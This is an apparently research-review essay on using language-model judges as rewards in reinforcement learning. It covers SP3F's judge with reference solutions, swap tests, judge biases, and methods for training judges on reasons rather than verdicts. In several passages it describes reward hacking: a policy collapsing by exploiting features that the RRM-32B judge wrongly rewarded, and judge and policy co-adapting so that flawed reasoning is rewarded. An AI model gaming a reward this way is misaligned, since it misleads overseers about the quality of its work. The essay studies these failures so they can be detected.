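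The last two stages marked "then" are alternatives that both start from the fine-tuned model. The automatic checks account for most of the improvement, and adding the judge raises the average by another 4.1 points. With the judge, scores rise by 12.3 points on MT Math100 and 7.2 on MGSM, but fall by 0.6 on Belebele and 2.4 on Global MMLU Lite.

The 36 points from the automatic checks probably overstate how much reasoning the policy learned. Before training, it scored 3.7% on Belebele in English, where guessing among four options would give 25%. It probably wasn't giving its answers in the required form, which the format reward corrects quickly. The comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version Qwen's developers trained on about eight times as much data, has the same weakness, since that model scored 1.4% on Belebele in Telugu. The policy trained without a judge also beat the Instruct model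 on average, so SP3F's advantage over that model is weak evidence that the judge helped. SP3F's lead in eight languages outside the training set, where it scored 58.3% on Belebele and the Instruct model 39.9%, has the same limitations.

The gains from the judge are largest in some of the languages where the policy was weakest, as expected if the judge helps when right answers are rare. On MT Math100, the policy's score rose from 12.6% to 35.9% in Telugu and from 11.9% to 27.1% in Swahili. But the share of its responses that passed the check for using the question's language fell from 97.2% to 68.2% in Telugu and from 96.0% to 77.4% in Swahili. Accuracy counts a right answer in any language, so part of the gain may come from the policy switching to a language in which it reasons better. Using an English reference solution might encourage this if the judge matches English responses to it more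 easily, although the policy loses a point for responding in the wrong language.

Language switching can't explain all of the gains. On MGSM, the Telugu score rose from 14.3% to 34.1% while every response stayed in Telugu. With the judge, the English score on MT Math100 also rose, from 61.6% to 67.8%, where there was no reason to switch languages.

### How much the solution adds

To find out whether the judge needed the solution, Sutawika and colleagues trained another policy with a judge that didn't see it. That policy averaged 63.5%, while SP3F, whose judge saw the solution, averaged 64.6%. The same SP3F model averages 61.91% in the main results. The averages differ because the comparison of judges includes only the nine languages that all four tests cover: Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. Sutawika and colleagues don't mention this restriction,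 but averaging SP3F's published scores over those nine languages gives exactly the figures in their comparison.

The same calculation for the policy trained without any judge puts all three on one footing:

| Reward | Average | MGSM | MT Math100 | Belebele | Global MMLU Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks alone | 60.6 | 68.7 | 45.5 | 72.4 | 55.7 |
| With a judge that doesn't see the solution | 63.5 | 74.2 | 53.6 | 71.5 | 54.7 |
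| With a judge that sees the solution | 64.6 | 75.3 | 56.8 | 72.7 | 53.7 |

Adding a judge without the solution raised the average by 2.9 points, and showing it the solution added another 1.1. On these figures, nearly three quarters of the judge's benefit doesn't depend on the gold rationale. The solution helped most on MT Math100, where it added 3.2 points. This makes sense because GPT-4o-mini is more likely to need help with competition problems than with simple word problems. On Global MMLU Lite, adding the judge and then showing it the solution each lowered the score by a point.

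Differences of this size could be due to chance. Sutawika and colleagues report one score for each policy, with no repeated training runs and no confidence intervals. Averaging over eight responses reduces the noise from sampling, but two training runs with the same reward can still produce different policies. MT Math100 has only 100 problems per language, so the 3.2-point difference is about three problems in each. The larger gap between training with and without a judge is less likely to be due to chance, especially on the mathematics tests.

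The paper also doesn't specify whether both policies' rewards kept the accuracy term. If they did, the policy whose judge didn't see the solution still received a point for matching the reference answer. The experiment would then measure what a worked solution adds to a reward that already checks the answer, not the effect of training without references. If only the privileged judge's policy had the accuracy term, some of its advantage would come from that. The close scores make it more likely that both had it. The judges' instructions also differ, since only the privileged judge has to pick the response closer to the solution.

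Seeing the reference solution made the judge more consistent. In groups of up to eight responses, the judge with the solution had cyclic preferences less often than the judge without it, although both produced more cycles as the groups grew. Fewer cycles make the reward easier to learn from, but they don't show that the judge is assessing the reasoning. A judge that always preferred the longer response would never produce a cycle, and one that always ranked right answers above wrong ones could produce cycles only among responses of the same correctness. Sutawika and colleagues examined the judge's choices more directly by swapping reasoning chains and answers between responses.

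They also had the judge without the solution compare the finished policies. In 73% of comparisons, it preferred the policy trained by the privileged judge to the one it had trained itself. Since models tend to favour outputs like their own, Sutawika and colleagues suggest that the privileged judge's policy may be better, rather than just good at satisfying the judge that trained it.

The difference in accuracy can explain very little of this preference. If the judge always chose a right answer over a wrong one and otherwise split its choices evenly, accuracies of 64.6% and 63.5% would give the more accurate policy less than 51% of the wins. The judge's other verdicts are also hard to fit to a single scale of quality. It preferred the privileged judge's policy to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 57% of comparisons, and its own policy to Instruct in 54%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the privileged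 judge's policy would then beat this judge's own policy about 53% of the time.

Something else must explain why this judge rates the two policies differently. It could be sounder reasoning, which final-answer scores would miss. It could also be length, layout or a style closer to the English solutions, any of which training with a privileged judge might encourage. The win rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and Sutawika and colleagues didn't have people assess the style of the responses.

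## Testing whether a judge pays for the reasoning or the answer

You can't tell from a policy's final-answer scores whether its judge rewarded good reasoning, so Sutawika and colleagues tested the SP3F judge, GPT-4o-mini, directly. They sampled responses from the fine-tuned policy and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. Then they joined reasoning chains from one group to answers from the other and had the judge choose between two responses. They counted a choice as correct if the judge picked the response whose chain had originally led to a right answer, which the table calls the good chain.

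| Answers attached to the chains | Judge with the solution | Judge without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer on the good chain, wrong answer on the bad one | 85.77% | 76.42% | +9.35 |
| Right answers on both | 77.16% | 81.08% | −3.92 |
| Wrong answers on both | 59.90% | 46.53% | +13.37 |

A judge that used only the final answers would score 100% when the answers differ and 50% when both are right or both are wrong. A judge that used only the reasoning chains would score the same in all three cases. GPT-4o-mini fits neither pattern. Given the reference solution, it usually picks the good chain when both answers are right, so it isn't just matching answers, but its accuracy falls by 17 points when both are wrong.

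Sutawika and colleagues say that the solution makes the judge more accurate on ordinary responses and better at recognising a good chain that ends in a wrong answer. They don't discuss the pairs in which both answers are right, where the judge picks the bad chain in 22.8% of cases with the solution and 18.9% without it. These pairs are the closest in the test to flawed reasoning with a right answer, which a judge is supposed to catch and an answer-matching program can't.

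The test also doesn't pair good chains that reach wrong answers with bad chains that reach right ones. Such pairs would show how much weight the judge gives to the reasoning and to the answer when they conflict.

### Why pairs with equally good answers matter most

SP3F's accuracy term stops the judge from ranking a wrong answer above a right one, so the judge mainly affects the order among responses with right answers and among those with wrong answers.

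The accuracies in the table can be turned into an expected difference in reward. Take a group of eight responses with equally good answers, four with good chains and four with bad ones. Let *q* be the judge's accuracy when it compares a good chain with a bad one, and suppose that comparisons between chains of the same kind average out at one half. Each response has seven opponents, so the expected win rates are

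good chain: (4*q* + 3 × ½) / 7

bad chain: (4(1 − *q*) + 3 × ½) / 7

and the gap between them is 4(2*q* − 1) / 7. The gap is the same for any other mix of good and bad chains in a group of eight. Sutawika and colleagues didn't measure these gaps, which follow from their accuracies and the assumptions above:

| Answers in the group | Gap with the solution | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 0.31 | 0.36 |
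| All wrong | 0.11 | −0.04 |

When every answer in a group is wrong, the judge without the solution scores the bad chains slightly higher than the good ones, while the judge with the solution scores the good chains slightly higher. When every answer is right, both judges score the good chains higher, but the margin is smaller with the solution. The solution improves the good chains' margin in the all-wrong groups by more than three times as much as it reduces it in the all-right groups.

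The nine-point improvement on ordinary responses matters less than it seems. When the good chains have right answers and the bad ones have wrong answers, the reward gap between them is 1.41 if the judge sees the solution and 1.30 if it doesn't. The accuracy check contributes 1 to the gap in both cases.

How often a group is all wrong or all right depends on how hard the problem is for the policy. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no right answer. At a success rate of 90%, 43% contain only right answers, and at 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are of either kind. All-wrong groups should be common early in training and on hard problems, and all-right groups later and on easy ones.

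This suggests the hypothesis that the solution helps most early in training, when it gives the judge some ability to rank failed attempts. Later, it may make the judge less sensitive to flaws in successful attempts than a judge that doesn't see the solution, though the gap of 0.31 still favours good chains. One possible cause is the prompt's instruction to choose the response closest to the solution. When both responses end in the solution's answer, the judge may treat them as about equally close and attend less to the steps.

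### Problems with the swap test

The hypothesis depends on a four-point difference that could be due to chance. Sutawika and colleagues give neither the number of pairs nor confidence intervals. If the two judges' errors were independent, the difference would need about 820 pairs to be significant at the usual 95% level. The 13-point difference for wrong answers would need only about 105. The test also used only one judge, which was a small model.

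A larger problem is that the test labels a chain good if its original answer was right and bad if that answer was wrong. In the coat problem, it would label the chain with two cancelling errors good because it ends in 90, and the chain that worked out 90 but then copied down 100 bad.

By this definition, the groups in the calculation can't occur in training. If all eight responses reach the right answer on their own, all eight chains count as good, and if they all reach wrong answers, all eight count as bad. The calculation assumes that the judge would be as accurate on real differences in reasoning within such a group as it was on the swapped responses. It may well be less accurate, because a flawed chain that reaches the right answer on its own probably looks more like a good chain than does a chain that led to 92 before its answer was swapped.

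Swapping can also produce responses that contradict themselves. Suppose the test attaches the right answer to the chain that adds the percentages:

*A rise of 25% and a cut of 10% make a rise of 15%. 15% of 80 is 12, and 80 + 12 = 92. Answer: 90.*

A judge can reject this response without knowing about percentages, because the answer doesn't match the last line of the reasoning. When both answers are right, the mismatch is in the response with the bad chain. When both are wrong, it is in the response with the good chain, which works out 90 and then gives some other number. A judge that only looked for contradictions would therefore do well on the first kind of pair and badly on the second. The judge without the solution shows this pattern, scoring 81% on the first kind and 47% on the second.

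A rough calculation can separate the two effects if a contradiction raises the judge's accuracy when both answers are right and lowers it by the same number of points when both are wrong. The average of the two accuracies then estimates how well the judge recognises good chains, and half the difference between them estimates the effect of contradictions.

| | Recognising good chains | Effect of contradictions |
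|---|---|---|
| With the solution | 68.5% | 8.6 points |
| Without the solution | 63.8% | 17.3 points |

On this reading, seeing the solution makes the judge better at recognising good reasoning chains, whether the answers are right or wrong. The judge does worse when both answers are right only because it relies less on contradictions. Real responses seldom contain contradictions, so showing the judge the solution would do no harm late in training. The benefit that Sutawika and colleagues emphasise would also be smaller, since only about 5 of the 13 points would come from better recognition of good chains.

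The assumption of equal shifts is untested, and the effect would be weaker if many chains stopped before stating a result. The swap test can't distinguish between the two readings. It is stronger evidence that the solution changes how the judge chooses than that it makes the judge worse at assessing successful attempts.

### How a visible answer affects the verdict on the reasoning

A judge can score the same chain of reasoning differently when it also sees the final answer. Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *VERIFY*, which develops a test made up of visual puzzles. They used responses from OpenAI's o1 to 40 puzzles, only six of which it answered correctly. Three language models each scored how well o1's reasoning matched a reference on a ten-point scale, once with o1's final choice included and once without it. The references were a reasoning path written by people and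 two expanded versions of it.

| Judge | Average score with the choice | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion parameters | 7.75 | 6.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 8.03 | 7.50 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 8.05 | 8.25 |

The figures are averages over the three references. Most of the choices were wrong, so they gave a judge little reason to raise its scores, yet both DeepSeek judges did. Bi and colleagues suspect that a final choice makes the reasoning look more complete. They call this a general bias of language models, but the Llama judge's scores fell slightly for all three references. With 40 puzzles and no error bars, the safest conclusion is that some judges' scores for reasoning depend on whether an answer is attached.

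The prompts were written to measure how closely two reasoning paths agreed, not whether either was valid. This makes the experiment more relevant to SP3F, whose judge also compares a response with a reference. But the scores aren't broken down by whether o1 solved the puzzle, so they can't show whether a right answer raises the score.

### How a visible chain affects the verdict on the answer

Reasoning also influences how judges assess answers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges whether an answer was correct, first without the reasoning behind it and then with it. The judges had no reference answer. On 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the model Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% correctly. The table gives the share of its wrong answers that each of two judges accepted and the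 share of its right answers that each rejected, calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with the chain | Right answers rejected, without and with the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weaker judge accepted almost everything once it saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught many more wrong answers but also rejected nearly half the right ones. Its accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because most answers were wrong. Persuasive reasoning affected even strong judges, and every judge accepted answers more often when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chains.

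Tu and colleagues asked their judges to assess only the answer, so they count it as a mistake when a judge rejects a right answer because of flawed reasoning. If the reward were for reasoning, the same verdict might be correct. Without labels for the reasoning chains, nobody can tell how many of the 44% had flawed reasoning and how many the judge rejected for no good reason.

They also edited the chains while leaving the answers alone. Adding four true but irrelevant statements to the start of each chain, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%. The same statements at the end lowered it only to 39.2%. Making all four statements false had no consistent further effect. At the start of the chain, it raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 18.4% to 23.4% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 61.0% to 47.6%.

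These results complicate any test that inserts errors into a chain of reasoning. A judge may reject the edited version because the text no longer flows, and an early edit may affect the judgment more than a late one. To measure sensitivity to reasoning, the test must compare each error with a harmless edit of the same length in the same place.

### Newer tests of right answers with flawed steps

*Justice or Prejudice?*, a 2024 catalogue of judge biases, includes a test for "fallacy oversight", the failure to notice logical errors. The judge compares two responses to a question, both with the right answer. GPT-4-Turbo rewrites the better response so that its reasoning is wrong but its conclusion stays the same. The judge should then switch to the other response.

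Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran this test with 500 pairs of responses to mathematics and science questions. They mainly studied typed decision models, which give a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. Breaking a response's reasoning lowered the probability a typical model gave that response by 0.83 on average. These models therefore detected most of the flaws, even though they saw no reference solution.

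The flaws were very easy to notice, though. The rewriting prompt specifies reasoning that is as convoluted and incorrect as possible. In one example about the price of a pen, the rewritten response refers to unicorn horns and "the square root of a dragon's scale". A judge that detects this could still miss a subtler error, such as a discount taken from the wrong price. Lukassen and colleagues also did no human checks of the rewritten responses beyond those in the original study.

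Their results for tone raise another doubt. When they used versions of the better response rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, even though the rewriting was meant to leave the content unchanged. If tone has such a large effect, a judge may reject the response about unicorns partly because of its style.

Small logical gaps are harder to catch. *LogicGraph* (2026) shows a derivation that reaches its conclusion from two facts but leaves out the rule connecting them. A formal verifier, which checks whether each step follows from its premises, rejected the step. The language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule. A judge given a full solution that includes the rule might fill the gap even more readily, though the example doesn't test that.

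A flawed response can also score higher because it resembles the material in the judge's prompt. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) analyses the mistakes of ProofGrader, an automatic grader based on OpenAI's o3. With one point of tolerance, ProofGrader overrated 10.8% of proofs and underrated 12.2%. Some of the overrated proofs had the sections and lemmas that the rubric led the grader to expect, but their central claim was false. In others, the grader treated a fatal error as a missing explanation and gave partial credit.

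### A better test

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to what a developer needs in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 United States mathematical olympiad and added errors that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. The marking scheme came from MathArena, a project that tests language models on competition mathematics. Two people then graded each of the 48 solutions. Language models graded them too, either with the reference solution and marking scheme or with only the problem and the candidate solution.

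Because these are proofs, a judge can't just compare final answers. But the experiment adds the reference solution and the marking scheme at the same time, so it can't isolate the effect of the solution. The flawed proofs are also edited copies of the reference, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge would treat a valid proof that uses another method.

A test for a reward judge could keep the planted errors and add pairs that separate the answer, the reasoning and resemblance to the solution. For the coat problem, whose gold rationale goes from 80 to 100 to 90, the pairs might be:

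| Pair | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 25% of 80 is 20, which makes 100. 10% of 100 is 10, and 100 − 10 = 90. | 25% of 80 is 20, which makes 100. 10% off always means 10 euros off, and 100 − 10 = 90. |
| Both answers wrong | 25% of 80 is 20, which makes 100. 10% of 100 is 8, and 100 − 8 = 92. | A rise of 25% and a cut of 10% make a rise of 15%. 15% of 80 is 12, and 80 + 12 = 92. |
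| Valid method that differs from the solution | 10% of 80 is 8, which leaves 72. 25% of 72 is 18, and 72 + 18 = 90. | 25% of 80 is 20, which makes 100. 10% off always means 10 euros off, and 100 − 10 = 90. |
| Answer and reasoning in conflict | 25% of 80 is 20, which makes 100. 10% of 100 is 8, and 100 − 8 = 92. | 25% of 80 is 20, which makes 100. 10% off always means 10 euros off, and 100 − 10 = 90. |
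| Harmless edit | 25% of 80 is 20, which makes 100. 10% of 100 is 10, and 100 − 10 = 90. | 25% of 80 is 20, which makes 100. A tenth of 100 is 10, and 100 − 10 = 90. |

Each flawed response contains one error, and every answer follows from the line before it, so the judge can't find the error by looking for an answer that contradicts the work. In the first three pairs, response A has the better reasoning. In the pair where both answers are wrong, A has the right plan but makes one arithmetic error, while B uses the wrong method from the start. Both arrive at 92, so neither answer is closer to the correct one. The harmless edit shows how much wording alone affects the judgment.

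The planted errors should vary in kind and position, and some should be missing steps like the one in *LogicGraph*. The edited text should match the original in length and tone. Planted errors may still differ from the ones a policy makes, so the test should also include real responses from different stages of training that have right answers but flawed reasoning.

People have to label the chains without knowing which ones contain planted errors. The two expert graders employed by Ospanov and colleagues gave the same grade, on a scale from 0 to 7, in 58% of cases and were within a point of each other in 85%. Asking for the first false step would probably produce more agreement than asking for a grade, and pairs the graders still disagree on are better left out of the main score.

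Each judge should see every pair in both orders and under four conditions: with no reference material, with the reference answer, with the full solution, and with a solution that has a false step but the right final answer. The instructions should otherwise stay the same, because SP3F's two judges differed in their instructions as well as their material. A second round could use the instructions from *RefGrader* (2025), under which the grader uses the reference only to check facts and logic and judges a different method "strictly on its own merits".

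The false solution shows whether the judge checks the steps or copies them from the reference. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a 2026 study of physics marking, supports including it. Models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had average marking errors of about 0.04 to 0.12 of the available marks, whether they were given a correct solution or none. When they were given a deliberately false solution, the average error rose to between 0.29 and 0.60, and some correct answers got almost no marks because they differed from the false solution.

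### How to read the results

If the judge scores close to 50% when both answers are right, it isn't rewarding reasoning in successful responses, however accurate it is overall. If it finds the flaw in those pairs but ranks the flawed chain above a valid one that uses another method, it is rewarding resemblance to the reference solution. A developer could then try the wording from *RefGrader* or add more reference solutions. If the judge often favors one of the two harmless versions, its other scores partly reflect wording.

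When one response has the right answer and the other has the better reasoning, no single verdict is correct, so we measure the share of comparisons that the response with the right answer wins. This share matters most when the judge's verdict is the whole reward, with no separate accuracy term like the one in SP3F.

The formula above converts each accuracy into a reward gap. In groups of eight, an accuracy of 60% gives good chains an average advantage of 0.11, and 80% gives them 0.34. Reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 pairs per condition if each condition uses different pairs, and usually fewer if all conditions use the same ones.

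Comparing the judge that sees the full solution with the judge that sees no material would test the hypothesis about early and late training. If the solution still lowers accuracy when both answers are right and neither response contradicts itself, the drop in the swap test was probably real. A developer could then train one policy with a judge that sees the solution only for groups without a right answer, and compare it with a policy whose judge always sees the solution. If the solution no longer lowers accuracy in the first comparison, there is no reason to hide it late in training.

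## Training the judge without teaching it to match answers

If a judge does badly on such a test, a developer can rewrite its prompt or train it. Training needs examples labelled with the correct verdict, and the judge learns whatever best predicts those labels. If the labels depend only on the final answer, training rewards the judge for recognising right answers, and any skill it gains at assessing reasoning is a by-product.

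A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on the source of its training labels. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026), researchers trained two judges for the strategy game Freeciv from the same model and on the same 3,592 pairs. One learned from the results of the recorded games, the other from the preferences of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These preferences agreed with the game results on 67.8% of all pairs but on only 48.9% of a difficult subset called trap pairs. On new trap pairs, the judge trained on game results was right 61.0% of the time and the other judge 39.1%. Each judge had only one training run and the margins of error just touch, but the result is what one would expect if a judge learns the labeller's mistakes.

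### Labels from final answers

Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, trained a single model first to judge solutions and then to write them. The judge reads a mathematics problem and one solution, writes a short critique and gives a verdict of 1 or 0. It sees no reference answer, but its label comes from one:

label = 1 if the solution's final answer equals the reference answer, and 0 otherwise

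The judge earns a reward of 1 when its verdict equals the label. Both coat solutions that end in 90 are labeled correct, so a judge that finds the two cancelling errors in one of them and rejects it loses the reward. It also loses the reward if it accepts the solution with sound reasoning and a copying slip.

Hiding the reference answer doesn't stop a judge from learning to match answers, because the judge can solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the solution's. Suppose that half the training solutions have right answers, as in Duo and colleagues' data, and that one in ten of those has a flawed chain of reasoning. A judge that rejected every flawed chain and every wrong answer would agree with 95% of the labels, while one that only compared answers, and solved every problem correctly, would agree with all of them.

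The method still improved the policy. After 145 steps of judging and 105 of solving, the model averaged 79.8% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 76.1% after 250 steps of solving alone. Its responses were 37% shorter on average. On five tests outside mathematics, the average rose from 73.7% to 78.1%. Judging practice alone gave 75.9% in mathematics, so the model needed to practise solving as well.

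These results measure how well the policy solves problems, not how well the judge detects flawed reasoning. In the second stage, a program compared the final answers, so the judge's verdicts never served as a reward for the policy. Judging other models' solutions may be good practice for solving problems, even if the resulting judge can't be trusted to assess solutions whose final answers are right.

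### Labels for individual steps

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, trained a judge to assess one step at a time. It sees the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, but no reference solution. To label a step, they had the policy continue from that point 16 times and counted how many continuations reached the right answer. Let *Q*ᵢ be that share after step *i*. One of their rules is

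step *i* is good if *Q*ᵢ / *Q*ᵢ₋₁ > *γ*

where *γ* was 0.7 for the larger of their two models. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed before a step and 4 of 16 after it, the ratio is 0.33 and the step counts as bad. A simpler rule calls a step good if at least one continuation succeeds, so it would accept this one.

The coat problem shows how these labels differ from Duo and colleagues'. The step labels below are what the ratio rule would probably give:

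| Case | Label for the whole solution | Labels for the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chain, right answer | Correct | All good |
| Flawed chain, right answer | Correct | All good, including the step with both errors |
| Sound chain, wrong answer | Wrong | Good until the copying slip |
| Flawed chain, wrong answer | Wrong | Bad where it adds the percentages |

Step labels give the sound chain credit for everything before the slip. But they don't expose the cancelling errors, because they measure only whether a step leads to the right answer. Once the policy has written that the discount is 10 euros, nearly every continuation will subtract 10 from 100 and get 90. The labels also miss any false step that the policy usually corrects later.

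Errors that cancel are uncommon, though, and the judge did learn to find errors. ProcessBench contains 3,500 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, and its score balances accuracy on correct and flawed solutions. Xiong and colleagues' best seven-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9 before majority voting. A classifier trained on the same labels, which gave verdicts without writing an analysis, scored 39.7. RL-TANGO, which trains a policy and judge together using only final-answer labels, scored 43.9. The systems differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

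The judge's scores also helped rank solutions that all had right answers. Xiong and colleagues used them to choose the best right-answer response to each problem, then fine-tuned the policy on the chosen responses. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 63.0%, compared with 60.9% when they selected by outcome alone. The two-point advantage over outcome selection is modest, but an answer-matching program couldn't have provided it because it would score all the right-answer responses the same.

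The proportion of good and bad labels matters too. Xiong and colleagues discarded some examples so that each label made up half the training data. Without this balancing, a judge trained with the ratio rule became too lenient. On ProcessBench's primary-school problems, its accuracy on correct solutions rose from 80.0% to 95.5%, but its accuracy on flawed ones fell from 66.5% to 42.5%.

Labelling takes a lot of compute because every step needs 16 continuations. For the seven-billion-parameter model, labelling took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, and training the judge took another five days.

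### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that explains its verdict can be right for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the responses. Wang and colleagues measured this with *rationale consistency*, the share of an expert's reasons that the judge also gives. They took comparisons with written expert comments from HelpSteer3, a collection covering general questions, code, science and several languages. They used GPT-5 to split the comments into separate reasons, leaving out general remarks, and kept comparisons with three to seven reasons. Each judge then listed five reasons, and another model matched the two lists, using each reason at most once so that a single vague remark couldn't count several times.

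The best of 19 models gave about 40% of the experts' reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The scores barely changed when a different model matched the judges' reasons to the experts'. A judge with good reasons can still score low, since it may have found valid ones that the expert left out. A judge that gives five reasons also can't match all of an expert's seven, which caps its score for that comparison at 71%.

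Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, used a simpler measure, *spurious correctness*. It is the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons don't match the gold judgment:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with mismatched reasons / all correct verdicts

A judge that prefers a sympathetic reply to an upset user because it has bullet points is right about the reply but would count as spuriously correct. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with nearly equal accuracy on three collections of preference comparisons:

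| Collection | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% and 74.7% | 40.0% and 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% and 88.5% | 20.1% and 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% and 65.1% | 36.9% and 62.4% |

They then used each judge to train the same policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy's average score on outside tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. The collapse is consistent with the policy having learned to exploit the features that RRM-32B wrongly rewarded.

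To see whether the pattern was general, Lai and colleagues compared seven judges with the policies trained with them. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of comparisons in which the judge got both verdict and reasons right, but at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the share in which it got the verdict right. Much of that difference depends on one judge, RRM-32B. Recalculating from the published scores without it gives correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for verdict and reasons together, and 0.65 to 0.81 for the verdict alone. Good reasons still predict a better policy, but verdict accuracy looks much more useful than it did in the original figures. Six judges, all built on two versions of Qwen3, are too few to establish how large the difference is.

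Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% of the total. The judge could get the same reward without checking details, so training did not reinforce checking them.

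### Rewarding the judge's reasons

R-Align adds the gold judgment to the judge's training. It works in four steps:

1. For each pair of responses, Gemini 3 Pro writes a gold judgment. If people supplied only a preference, the model has to explain it. If they also left comments, as in HelpSteer3, it combines them.
2. The judge reads the question and the two responses without the gold judgment. It writes its reasons and picks a response.
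3. A checking model reads the judge's reasons alongside the gold judgment. It picks out the decisive points in the gold judgment and decides whether the judge named them.
4. For reinforcement learning, the judge gets a reward of 1 if both the verdict and the reasons pass, and 0 otherwise.

The two coat solutions both end in 90, and the gold judgment names the errors in the flawed one. A judge that picks the sound solution for its clear layout would get 1 from a reward based only on verdicts, but 0 from R-Align, which also requires it to find the error.

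Lai and colleagues trained judges of eight and 14 billion parameters this way, then had each train a policy whose average score had been 53.9%. These are the results for the larger judge, with the first two columns measured on HelpSteer3:

| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Spurious correctness | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1% |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4% |
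| Trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7% |

With the smaller judge, the policy averaged 59.7% when the judge had learned with R-Align and 57.6% when it had learned from verdicts alone. Most of the improvement came from open-ended conversation. On the 2025 AIME problems, the policy scored 67.6% before training, 64.8% when its 14-billion-parameter judge had learned from verdicts alone, and 67.2% when the judge had learned with R-Align. In mathematics, R-Align reduced the loss from training on general requests but didn't improve the policy's reasoning.

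When used as a reward, the R-Align judge is given only the question and two responses, one from the policy and one written in advance by another model. The policy gets +1 if its response wins and −1 otherwise, with a limit on length. The other model's response is used for comparison and isn't treated as an accepted solution. Gold judgments are therefore needed only for the fixed set of pairs that trains the judge, with no new ones required as the policy changes. This is closer to Vapnik and Vashist's idea of privileged information than a judge that is always given the solution, because the R-Align judge must learn to work without the extra material.

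Most of the expense is in training the judge, because every pair needs a gold judgment and every judgment the judge writes during training needs a check. Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive for the checks, so Lai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that agreed with it fairly well. Its F1 score against Gemini 3 Pro, which balances missed matches against false ones, was 84 to 91 out of 100. They also compared Gemini 3 Pro with people on 53 examples and got an F1 score of 90.

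Wang and colleagues give the judge partial credit for reasons that match an expert's and multiply it by the verdict reward, so a wrong verdict earns nothing. Matches earn more credit when they come earlier in the judge's list. If an expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the credit is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If only its third and fourth match, the credit is (1/3 + 2/4) / 4, or 0.21. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

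The combined reward raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 to 37.2%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the larger judge was 82.0% accurate when trained with the combined reward and 75.7% accurate when trained on verdicts alone. A policy trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard general requests the difference was two points, within the margins of error.

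The two groups disagree about who can write the gold judgments. Wang and colleagues use human reasons and doubt that models can replace them, since even the best models gave so few of the experts' reasons. Lai and colleagues take strong models' low spurious correctness as evidence that the decisive reasons are fairly objective. Gemini 3 Pro's spurious correctness was only 5.6% on HelpSteer3, but it had also written the gold judgments and did the checking. It was also prompted to defend the given preference, citing tone or formatting if necessary, so a wrong preference will produce a well-argued gold judgment in its favour.

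Another problem in mathematics is that a gold judgment may say only that response A is better because it reaches the correct answer, 90, and response B doesn't. A judge rewarded for giving that reason is still learning to match answers. Training on pairs of responses with the same final answer would prevent this, because the gold judgment would have to give another reason. Such pairs would also suit a judge that reads a reference solution, though neither study trained one.

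### Training the judge and the policy together

Retraining the judge on the policy's latest responses can teach it to reject errors that a fixed judge would keep rewarding, but only if the labels mark them as errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the policy learns from pairs labelled by a judge that doesn't see the reference solution, so those labels can't correct the judge.

Labels based on final answers would correct a judge that had started to accept wrong answers, but they wouldn't stop a policy from learning to reach right answers through flawed steps. A judge that penalized those steps would lose reward in its next round of training. The policy would then have even less incentive to avoid them, so its reasoning would get worse while the judge and the policy came to agree more.

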